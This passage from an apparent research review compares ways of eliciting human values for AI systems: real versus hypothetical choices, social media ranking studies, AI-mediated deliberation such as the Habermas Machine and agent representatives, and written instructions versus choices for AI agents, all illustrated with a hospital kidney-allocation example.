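Colman and colleagues suggest that people in a calm state misjudge how strong feelings will affect them. Whatever the cause, the hospital can't correct its survey answers by a fixed amount, because the size and direction of the gap depend on the harm and on who is choosing.

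In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn's team replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. Across two studies, 794 participants had to decide whether a painful shock would go to two people or to a third person instead. Unlike in the mouse study, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict real choices, "moderately" according to the paper's abstract. In an essay for a general audience, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". The evidence now favours a real but limited link between hypothetical and real choices, stronger than the mouse study suggested.

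Participants in the follow-up faced the same choice again after watching the first shocks, and about a third changed their decision. Most of those who switched wanted to share the pain fairly. Their answers were unstable in the simple sense that they changed, but a person who consistently valued equal burdens would have had to switch.

The participants' explanations also show that people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone who let the two people receive the shock might have refused on principle to harm the third. Others thought that pain was easier to bear in company, or didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. A record of who pressed the button wouldn't distinguish between these reasons.

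None of these experiments shows that real choices reflect people's values better than hypothetical ones. The students had 20 seconds to decide about the mice, with an experimenter in the room, and some might have endorsed the answer they gave at home more readily than what they did in the laboratory. Real choices are the better evidence if the hospital wants to predict what surgeons will do under pressure, but they may not be if it wants to know which decisions surgeons would stand by.

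### Posts people react to and posts they want

Social media companies observe a great deal of their users' behaviour and use it to decide what to show them. In 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a post. Milli and colleagues tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like them. Because the chronological posts also came from accounts people had chosen, the comparison helps separate the effect of the ranking from users' choices about whom to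 follow.

The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the posts in the chronological feed typically varied.

| What participants reported | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How they felt about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
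| How much they wanted to see the posts, overall | +0.06 |
| How much they wanted to see the political posts | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The extra time didn't mean that they wanted the political posts it selected. But users rated the selected posts as a whole slightly higher than the chronological ones, so their behaviour was some evidence of what they wanted. The two negative effects in the table are also fairly small.

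An alternative to ranking posts by engagement is to rank them by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the 10 posts each user rated highest out of roughly 20. The selection contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. However, partisanship fell almost entirely because the selection included fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side also fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues therefore warn that ranking by stated preference alone could reinforce what people already believe.

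This result may depend on the small set of posts available. About half of them came from the engagement ranking, so users may have had few civil posts from their opponents to choose from. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. But the researchers, not the users, chose that rule, and it puts civility ahead of other things users might care about.

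Wanting to see a post is still a preference. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared behaviour with values more directly in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, asked about their values, and used a language model to identify which of Schwartz's 19 values each post in their feeds expressed. They then measured how closely the users' ranking of values agreed with the ranking in their feeds, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

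Posts from accounts people followed moderately matched their values (0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to promote conflicted slightly with those values (−0.15). The conflict was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

Users' replies may explain why. The posts users liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party, but the posts they replied to hardly matched at all (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. If people reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm may learn to show them more such posts, which draw more replies. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally,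 and they had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. About 65 of the 961 actions (6.8%) were replies.

Even so, the results suggest that some behaviour is better evidence of values than other behaviour. People usually follow an account on purpose, but they may write an angry reply in a few seconds. If the hospital trained software on its surgeons' behaviour, the decisions they reached after discussing a case would probably be better evidence of their values than the time they spent looking at each patient's file.

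### When logs and interviews measure different things

What people say can also differ from what logs show because researchers measure the two differently. In Anthropic's interviews with professionals, 65% said that AI mainly augmented their work, meaning that they worked on tasks together with it, and 35% said that it mainly automated tasks. Anthropic's logs of Claude use showed a much more even split, with augmentation in 47% of tasks and automation in 49%.

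The interviews were tallied by person and the logs by task, so the difference between them doesn't show that people exaggerate how much they collaborate with AI. Someone who spends all morning working on a report with Claude, then asks it to write nine short emails, could honestly say that AI mainly augments their work, even though nine of their ten logged tasks would be automated.

The two samples also differed. Anthropic recruited the professionals through crowdworker platforms, and they may have used other companies' AI systems for some of their work. People may also rewrite Claude's answers after a chat ends, and those edits wouldn't appear in the logs. Anthropic lists inaccurate self-reports as one of several possible explanations, and it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

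In any case, the comparison concerns habits, not values. If the professionals had overstated how much they collaborated, they would have misjudged their own behaviour, but they might still care about staying involved in their work.

### Whole lives instead of wages

An invented scenario may sometimes be better evidence than real behaviour. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue this about how much people value a longer life compared with a higher income. Dangerous jobs pay more, but they also differ from safe ones in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra pay compensates for the risk. The people who take these jobs may also care less about danger than most people do.

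The researchers instead showed Americans pairs of completed life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story was a few paragraphs long and covered the person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied some of the details. The person could die at any age from 60 to 90, and their income could be up to a third above or below a typical figure for their occupation. Some stories also mentioned hardship at work or good health.

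This design avoids several problems with wage data. The researchers varied income and age at death independently, so they could estimate a weight for each, much as the pairwise model does for kidney patients. Respondents knew how long each person lived, so they didn't have to judge small risks. The sample also wasn't limited to people who had chosen dangerous work.

The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. Income, length of life and hardship at work clearly affected their choices, while the effects of good health and year of birth were too uncertain to interpret. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time. The order of the stories also affected their choices, although it had nothing to do with how good either life was.

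The study was mainly a test of whether a language model could reproduce these preferences. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's choice did, partly because its answers were more consistent. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs. Telling it about a respondent's background and attitudes made little difference, so it was better at predicting what most people prefer than how one person differs from them.

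Abdel Haq and colleagues did not compare their estimates with estimates from wages, so their case for life stories rests on the weaknesses of wage data. The stories also have weaknesses, since nobody really chooses between two complete lives, and respondents lost nothing by choosing one they would have hated.

The hospital's records have much the same problem as wage data. If the younger patients were usually healthier as well, no one can tell from the records whether surgeons cared about age or health. Scenario choices could separate the two, just as they could separate Ana's reasons from Ben's.

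## Reflection and deliberation

The hospital's records and surveys show what people decide with the information and ideas they already have, so they don't show what Ben would decide after talking to a patient whose doctor referred her late.

Discussion of this kind helped change the rules for kidney transplants in the United States. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how, in the early 2000s, the system considered patients' time on the waiting list and the extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether it was unfair to elderly people and some demographic groups, and whether it recognised that some cases were more urgent. Patients, experts and advocates debated these questions in public consultations, and many rounds of feedback led to a new formula that weighed ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years.

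### Reflection, deliberation and votes

For reflection, the hospital could ask Ana to review her forty choices on her own and say which she still accepts. For deliberation, it could bring Ana, Ben, a nurse and two patients together to argue about the cases before each judges them again. It could also invite thousands of people to submit short statements online and vote on one another's.

Online voting of this kind doesn't require anyone to exchange reasons, though people often call it deliberation. If Ben votes for "Waiting time should count most", the other voters don't learn why, and he never has to answer those who disagree. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) describes "collective dialogues" about chatbots that included a stage called deliberation, in which prompts asked participants to share and consider personal experiences, trade-offs and possible outcomes. Participants then submitted more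 than 1,000 statements about what a chatbot should achieve or avoid. The researchers combined real votes on these statements with votes that a model predicted. This is guided reflection followed by a vote, unless participants also respond to each other's reasons.

Votes show the hospital how many people accept a statement as it stands, while a discussion can also show whether they still accept it after hearing a good objection.

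### What an exchange of reasons could add

Deliberation could inform people, show them other people's reasons, make them aware of conflicts between values, and give them a shared vocabulary. The hospital could measure each of these effects by testing participants before and after they meet.

| Possible gain | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A nurse explains that some doctors refer patients late | Scores on a factual quiz, compared with those of people who only read a briefing |
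| Other people's reasons | Ben hears why a patient dreads a lottery | Ben states the patient's view, and the patient judges whether he has it right |
| Conflicts between values | Ana sees that rewarding long waits can cost years of life | The number of conflicts each person can list without help |
| Shared vocabulary | The group discovers that "fairness" means a queue to Ben and equal treatment to Ana | How often participants apply the word to the same new cases |

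Agreement isn't in the table, because people can understand each other better and still disagree. Political scientists have developed a measure that allows for this, the Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains. Participants rate a few dozen statements about a topic and rank a smaller number of policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings agree and how closely their rankings agree, both on a scale from −1 to +1. The index depends on the gap between these two figures, averaged over all pairs:

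index = 1 − 2 × average gap

Suppose Ana and Ben agree closely about what matters in kidney allocation (0.8) but much less about which policy to adopt (0.2). The gap is 0.6, which gives an index of −0.2. If a discussion brings them to 0.7 on what matters and 0.6 on policies, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. If they disagreed equally about both, the gap would be zero and they would score a perfect 1.

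A high score shows that a group consistently connects its reasons to its policies, but the reasons may still be bad. A group that consistently relied on false information could also score highly.

### The value deliberation process

In *Value Deliberation*, Pigmans (2020) developed a procedure for disputes in which people can't agree on what the problem is. One such dispute concerned flooding in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. Policymakers wanted to widen the river upstream of the city, but this required land from rural owners who had no flooding problem. Some of those involved refused to speak to each other directly, and the search for an acceptable plan took more than ten years. Pigmans thought people in such disputes should discuss the values behind their positions and try to understand each other before seeking agreement.

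The procedure has eight steps, with an independent facilitator:

1. Participants formulate the options.
2. They give arguments for and against each option.
3. Each person ranks the options from most to least acceptable.
4. Each person says which values are relevant to each option, and whether the option promotes or threatens them.
5. The group discusses these values.
6. Each person ranks the options again.
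7. The group compares the two rankings.
8. Participants evaluate the process and how it affected them.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology ran an online version with two panels of experts on autonomous weapons, including soldiers, policymakers, researchers and people from industry. They invited 33 people, of whom 14 took part and 12 gave usable answers. The participants considered an armed drone protecting soldiers who were clearing explosives from a road. When the drone detected people aiming weapons at the soldiers, it could warn them, ask permission to fire, or fire automatically. Participants could also reject every option.

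The group's ranking changed in one place after the discussion. Participants had preferred a drone that fired automatically after recognising weapons to one that also used facial recognition to identify the people as enemies with 99% confidence. Afterwards they preferred the drone with facial recognition. The option of only warning the soldiers stayed first.

Most participants said that they had not changed their ranking, or had not meant to. The researchers suggest that the discussion may have influenced some of them unconsciously. But people also change their answers without any discussion, as they did in the kidney surveys, and this study had no comparison group that ranked the options twice without discussing them. One person could also have caused the whole change in the combined ranking. The procedure adds up the positions that participants give each option and ranks the option with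 the lowest total first. If the two options had totals of 50 and 51, one participant who swapped them could have reversed their order.

The discussion was more informative. Military participants thought the 99% figure made the drone more reliable, while a computer vision expert considered it too uncertain. Survey ratings of reliability could have hidden this disagreement. Participants worked from a list of 16 values and named ten more, including precaution and the mental health of the troops. A dozen people are enough to show that a list is incomplete, but too few to estimate how many others share the missing values. The researchers had fixed the options in advance, so the panels couldn't propose a better one.

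### From a discussion to software

The experts' rankings don't show how a drone should respond in a slightly different situation. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, designed two workshops at the Dutch research organisation TNO that come closer to producing a software specification. Their example was an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. It estimates the risk of a flare-up and advises patients to manage at home, take medication or contact a health professional.

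In the first workshop, three of the organisation's staff spent two hours on stories about the app, which the researchers had based on a focus group with health professionals and two patients. Participants wrote down their thoughts alone for five minutes before speaking, then argued about whether the app should take smoking into account. One said that smokers might hide their habit if they felt judged, while another said that an app that ignored smoking would treat symptoms but not their cause.

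The researchers identified ten values in the discussion, including fairness, privacy and patient autonomy. Participants struggled to name values, so the facilitator often suggested a name and checked it with them. The researchers categorised the remaining comments later. The list therefore partly reflects the researchers' interpretation, much as the values cards in Moral Graph Elicitation partly reflect the language model's interpretation.

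The second workshop involved a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who had COPD. The researchers used published research to break three of the values down into measurable factors, such as pain and stress. Each participant chose the most important factors alone, and the group then agreed on three. They placed these on a board, with more space between factors that differed more in importance. Next they put coloured chips on five-point scales to show which advice was acceptable at each level, for example when breathlessness became serious enough for a patient to contact a professional. Finally, they considered combinations of factors and decided that the app should follow whichever factor called for the most cautious advice.

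A developer could use these thresholds more easily than a statement that well-being matters. Participants also added a factor missing from the researchers' cards, shortness of breath, because it is a more typical symptom of COPD than pain. They refused to let staff shortages limit a patient's care, although pressure on the health system was one of the three values the researchers had chosen. But they also said that shortages were uncommon in COPD care, and Ziegfeld and colleagues warn that participants' answers might change if that were not true.

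The workshops tested whether the method was usable, and with three participants they can't show whether another group would set similar thresholds. The paper is also unclear about the final record. It lists lifestyle as one of the group's three factors in one passage, but says in another that the group left it out because it overlapped with how well patients followed their treatment. Ziegfeld and colleagues had not yet worked out how to turn the board into a mathematical model.

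### Reflection with a language model

A person can also develop thresholds and exceptions alone. In Blair, Larson and Law's *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), participants explained their judgments to GPT-3.5, which the study then used as a *reward model* to predict their later judgments. A reward model scores an AI system's behaviour so that developers can train the system to behave better. Developers usually build one from many people's answers, but this study built one for each person.

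In the main study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent behaved respectfully while it picked apples on a small farm that it shared with others. Each participant explained their judgments of a few varied examples. The language model then guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others, and they explained why these did or didn't matter. It also asked about the example it classified with the least confidence. Afterwards, participants judged 50 scenarios.

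The reflective dialogue raised accuracy on new scenarios to 68%, from 59% when people explained their judgments of examples without it. In a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. Guessing would give about 50%, and even with the dialogue, predictions were wrong about a third of the time in both studies. An ordinary model trained on 30 of each person's judgments did better on the car dilemmas, at 79%, though the reflective version needed only six examples.

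Participants judged respect by very different features. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the farm, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. A single reward model for "respect" would have hidden these differences.

The language model's suggestions also led some participants to revise their definitions of respect. Blair and colleagues treat this as a benefit of reflection. But participants talked to the system before making the judgments used to test it, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from steering people towards features the model had proposed. Judgments collected a week later, without a reminder of the conversation, would be a better test.

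### Community groups, public votes and an AI mediator

Group methods for eliciting values for AI systems vary in how much participants talk to each other. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held a series of discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about what language models should and shouldn't say. Participants evaluated examples of a model's output, so they had something specific to disagree about. Bergman and colleagues conclude that such discussions can bring out views that people hold but haven't put into words. The discussions were deliberative, but within limits set by the researchers, who, according to *CALMA* (2025), selected the sample dialogues and defined the themes in advance.

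*CALMA* discusses STELA together with Collective Constitutional AI because both try to find out which values a particular group wants a model to follow, though they collect different evidence. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gathered votes on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers turned the results into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. It also describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern the model.

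Collective Constitutional AI is therefore better described as public voting than as deliberation. For the hospital, a similar vote could show that most people want waiting time to count. But if the minority included patients with late referrals, the vote wouldn't give them a chance to explain the problem with counting it to everyone else.

The *Habermas Machine* falls between voting and discussion. Its name refers to the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A typical group had five members and discussed political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age:

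1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to choose which to show.
3. Members rank the statements they see, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
4. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which members rank in the same way.
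5. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by randomly choosing one participant in each of 75 groups to act as a mediator. Group members preferred the system's statements to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The system wrote longer statements, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

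When the system revised a statement using participants' critiques, the participants preferred the revision to the original 64 to 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which every participant wrote a critique but the system sometimes ignored the critiques. Groups still ranked the revised statements higher when the system had used their critiques.

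Participants' opinions also moved closer together after they used the system, but the opinions of people who exchanged views directly did not. Flechtner argues that this doesn't show how participants reached common ground. They may have considered opposing reasons, or the system may have found wording that nobody minded. The experiment with ignored critiques shows that the system responded to objections, but doesn't show whether the participants did. A group deciding about kidneys might endorse "both need and waiting time matter" and still disagree about every difficult case. The hospital could check by asking each member to judge new cases before and after deliberating, and to explain the view of someone who disagrees.

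### Facilitators that people like

An AI system can also take part in group discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people divide real donations, worth $7,200 in total, among charities. For each decision, participants divided the money privately, discussed it by text for five minutes in groups of three, and then divided it privately again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

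The first study compared facilitators based on three different language models. In the second, with 675 people, some discussions had no facilitator, while in others a language model either summarised what people said or asked questions when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons. Participants preferred having a facilitator, but it didn't significantly increase agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100.

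Many participants said that the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive. But participants contributed about as unequally with a facilitator as without one, measured by the number of messages each person sent, and they sent slightly fewer messages overall. Message counts don't measure whether people felt listened to, so participants may have noticed a real benefit that the counts missed. Still, the hospital couldn't treat their satisfaction as evidence that everyone had contributed equally.

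The facilitators also influenced where the money went. People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than with no facilitator when the facilitator asked questions, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Parisi and colleagues hadn't designed the study to test this, so the result needs to be replicated. They suggest that facilitators made unusual proposals more prominent by restating them. If a facilitator repeated one member's suggestion to halve the weight on waiting time, the group might treat it as a starting point even if nobody else supported it.

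### Agents that deliberate for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) let AI agents argue on people's behalf. In a study published in November, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among priorities for AI safety. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then represented them in a discussion among agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy without discussion.

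| Process | Satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Taking part in person | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | 6.9 |
| One AI system, no discussion | 6.1 |

On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single system and taking part in person. On the simple rating in the table, it closed only a little over half. Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

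People's own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they took part themselves and by 13.9 after an agent represented them, a statistically significant difference. No comparison group answered the same questions twice without discussion in between, so it is hard to say how much of either change came from hearing reasons. The "direct" discussions involved no other humans. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked whether they would rather use an agent or talk to other people.

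In a further experiment with 5,947 discussions, language models also played the people represented. An agent had more influence on the final budget if its instructions told it to write more, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. If the hospital used agents like these, patients who knew how to instruct them could gain an advantage over those who didn't.

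Flechtner questions whether language models can deliberate when a problem has no correct answer. In 1,980 runs, groups of five agents answered surveys about 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, and in two thirds of the runs they discussed the topic between surveys. The table compares agents explicitly instructed to deliberate well with human groups, but the agents' score for discussion quality also includes agents with simpler instructions.

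| Measure | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Difference between members' views beforehand | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that difference | −1.21 | +0.26 |

The agents were as polite as people and gave reasons equally well, but they started with much more similar views and gained less from talking. Their gains were largest on practical questions, such as what to do about a local bridge, and were negative on some ethically contested ones. Flechtner also gave agents different personas based on real survey answers. The personas made the agents' initial views more diverse than those of human groups, but the index still didn't rise. That pilot included only 60 discussions on three topics.

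The comparison is limited because its agents had only two rounds of discussion and its models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) points to a related problem. It used 498 agents built from the records of people surveyed for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Debate also didn't consistently bring the agents closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

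Agents may be more useful as prompts for human discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used a language model during a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability to suggest what absent stakeholders might say. Participants said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but that its contributions were sometimes too general. If a model's suggestions led the hospital's group to consider patients in remote areas, the group could then invite one.

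### Objections to deliberation

People may change their minds because they don't want to disagree with the group. Support for the majority position grew in the Habermas Machine experiments, and a vote alone can't show whether that came from persuasion or pressure. Conformity could also reduce coverage. In a grassland study described in the next section, groups voiced fewer values. But in the health study by Stein and colleagues, people changed few of their valuations after a discussion. People can disagree more easily if they write privately before the discussion and give a private judgment afterwards. The hospital could ask Ana again a few weeks later, without the rest of the group there.

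Confident speakers can have more influence even when everyone gets equal speaking time. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, each agent sent one message per round, but the wordier and less cooperative agents had more effect. The Habermas Machine avoids part of this problem by collecting opinions in private and counting everyone's predicted ranking. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that, after processing critiques, the system gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. The same paper warns that a language model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. A private process can therefore reduce the influence of confident speakers but put these writers at a disadvantage.

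Whoever prepares the material can also influence the result. If the hospital's briefing describes kidney failure caused by drinking but not late referrals, participants will probably talk about drinking. Surveys have the same problem because they also have to describe the cases. Participants in a discussion can point out what is missing, as the health workers did when they added shortness of breath, but only if one of them knows about it. The hospital could have people with opposing views write the briefing together, and give different groups different versions to see how much the answers depend on the briefing. It could also survey participants after they read the briefing and again after the discussion, to separate the effects of reading and discussing.

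Most of the studies of face-to-face or live online discussions have too few participants to represent a population. This matters less if the hospital uses such discussions to discover values and then surveys thousands of people to see how many share those values. But the survey can't reproduce the discussions, because its respondents haven't heard the same reasons. The political scientist James Fishkin describes this as a three-way tension between including many people, giving them an equal voice and having them consider the issues carefully. AI systems may ease this tension by making mediation cheaper, but people still need time to read, think and answer. If an agent deliberates in Ana's place, she saves that time but loses much of her opportunity to change her mind.

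The hardest objection is that a changed view isn't necessarily a better one. Ana gave waiting time less weight after a nurse told her about late referrals. Someone who thinks waiting time should count most could say that the nurse had distracted her with a sad story. The hospital can't check her new answer against the correct one, because people disagree about what that is. It also can't rely on how satisfied she is with the discussion, since participants in the charity study preferred facilitators that influenced their decisions.

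The hospital can, however, test whether the reason Ana gives is what changed her mind. She says she changed it because waiting time partly reflects how quickly doctors refer their patients. The hospital could show her cases in which every patient was referred promptly. If she gives waiting time its old weight in those cases, her change depended on the information, as she says. If she still gives it little weight, something else changed her mind, and the hospital should ask her what it was. The test can't settle whether late referrals ought to matter, but if Ana's explanation holds up, the hospital will have a reason that Ben and the patients can examine for themselves.

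## What happens when methods are compared

The hospital now has several records of Ana's values. She rated fairness at 6 out of 6, a model of her forty choices relied mainly on the patients' ages, and she gave waiting time less weight after the discussion with the nurse. If these records support choosing different patients, the methods may have measured different things, or Ana may have changed her mind between them. Her answers may also vary from day to day, as many people's did in the kidney surveys.

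To separate these explanations, researchers need to use more than one method with the same people on the same subject. Ideally they would also vary the order of the methods, repeat one to measure ordinary inconsistency, and judge the results by a test that doesn't resemble any of the methods. Existing studies do only some of this.

### Written instructions and lottery choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared instructions with choices in an online experiment. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. One agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received only the person's first 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Participants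 had a reason to take care because their bonus could depend on an agent's choice. Ellis and Huang analyzed the results for 267 people, after excluding six whose instructions contained nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted text into their instructions.

| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
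| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and people's own instructions was small but statistically clear. Compared with knowing nothing about the person, the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs. As in the kidney surveys, pairs on which almost everyone agrees reveal little about any one person.

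Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so a text can hold the necessary information. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own texts averaged 239. But Claude worked from the 13 choices, so its instructions were choice data in another form and don't show that people could have written something equally good with more time. The result also depended on the model. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions reached only 71%. An interview might have helped people explain themselves, as it sometimes did in Li and colleagues' experiments, but this experiment didn't include one.

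The better method also varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and both worked equally well for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest among people whose decisions broke a standard rule of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under the standard theory, dividing both chances by four should not change the preference.

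Among people who showed none of the four such patterns the experiment could detect, instructions worked about as well as choices. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent given instructions and by 2.6 for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more of the patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Ben may have the same difficulty if his rule about waiting time has several exceptions that he recognises only when he sees a case.

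People were poor judges of which method suited them. Before making their new choices, they decided which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not clearly better than guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

When agents were given both records and the two conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. So if a hospital gave its software both Ana's explanation and her choices, the company that trained the model would partly determine which one the software followed.

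The test favoured choices because it consisted of more choices of the same kind. Instructions might do better in unfamiliar situations, where a general rule such as Ben's about income still applies. Attitudes to risk are also not moral values, and few people would defend a taste for long shots as a principle. The experiment is good evidence that people have trouble describing how they trade off numbers, but much weaker evidence about whether they can say which considerations matter to them.

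### Stated priorities and ratings of AI answers

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made a comparison closer to everyday use of AI. They analysed 1,396 participants from PRISM, the dataset in which people described what they wanted from a chatbot and then talked to several. Each participant had rated how important seven qualities were in an AI model, such as being factual, safe or creative. In later conversations, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer.

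Whether people's ratings matched their priorities depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. In one analysis, they used features of the text, such as numbers and capitalised words for factual content and cautious phrases for safety. On average across the seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority did not noticeably favour answers with more of the matching feature. In another analysis, they used other participants' impressions of each model. People who gave a quality higher priority tended to favour models that others thought were strong on it.

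The same survey answers therefore seemed informative in only one of the two analyses. When researchers report a gap between what people say and what they choose, part of it may come from a poor measure of what people meant. The mismatch between rated and fitted weights in the kidney study could have a similar cause, although the patients' features were at least explicit there.

Answer length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature the researchers measured, but the survey had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments on earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not clearly predict this, so specific complaints were more informative here than the general survey.

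Knowing what people had said or chosen before did little to help predict their next judgments. A model based on everyone's ratings put pairs of answers in the right order 65.8% of the time. Using a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve on this, and neither did using weights that the researchers estimated from that person's other ratings. Written comments added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group, which used no personal information, added 1.11 points.

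These results are consistent with the lottery experiment. Chen and colleagues found that people did differ consistently in what they rewarded, but a median of six conversations was too few to estimate those differences for each person. Two chatbot answers can differ in many more ways than two lotteries, which differ only in their prizes and chances. The hospital's patient profiles are more like the lotteries. If the hospital wanted to learn from surgeons' full written case notes, it would probably need far more decisions from each surgeon.

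### Three ways of asking about grassland

Environmental researchers have compared methods by the range of values they bring out, which the studies of prediction don't measure. Kuhn, Cebrián-Piqueras and colleagues, in *How methods influence nature's values we find* (2025), interviewed 39 people who managed or restored grassland in Gifhorn, a district in northern Germany. Each interview used three formats, always in the same order:

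1. **Open questions.** Interviewees described their connection with the local grassland, what they valued about it, what it contributed to their well-being, and whether restoring it was important.
2. **Agreement ratings.** They said how far they agreed with 22 statements, each expressing a different reason for valuing grassland.
3. **Ranking and tokens.** From the statements they strongly agreed with, they picked and ranked their top five, then divided ten tokens among them.

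| Value | Open questions | Agreement ratings | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, nature's own worth, beauty | Often mentioned | High | High |
| Grassland as part of one's identity | Often mentioned | Low | Low |
| Social responsibility | Rarely mentioned | High | High |
| Sense of place, heritage, inspiration | Rarely mentioned | High | Low |
| Social relations, learning | Rarely mentioned | Low | Low |

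No single format would have shown all of this. One interviewee said that managing grassland sustainably was what they had always dreamed of, and connected it with their personality and choice of degree. A prewritten statement about identity doesn't capture such a story, which may be why it drew less agreement. By contrast, people seldom brought up social responsibility themselves, but they agreed with it and gave it tokens once they saw it on a list. Privacy follows a similar pattern in surveys about AI.

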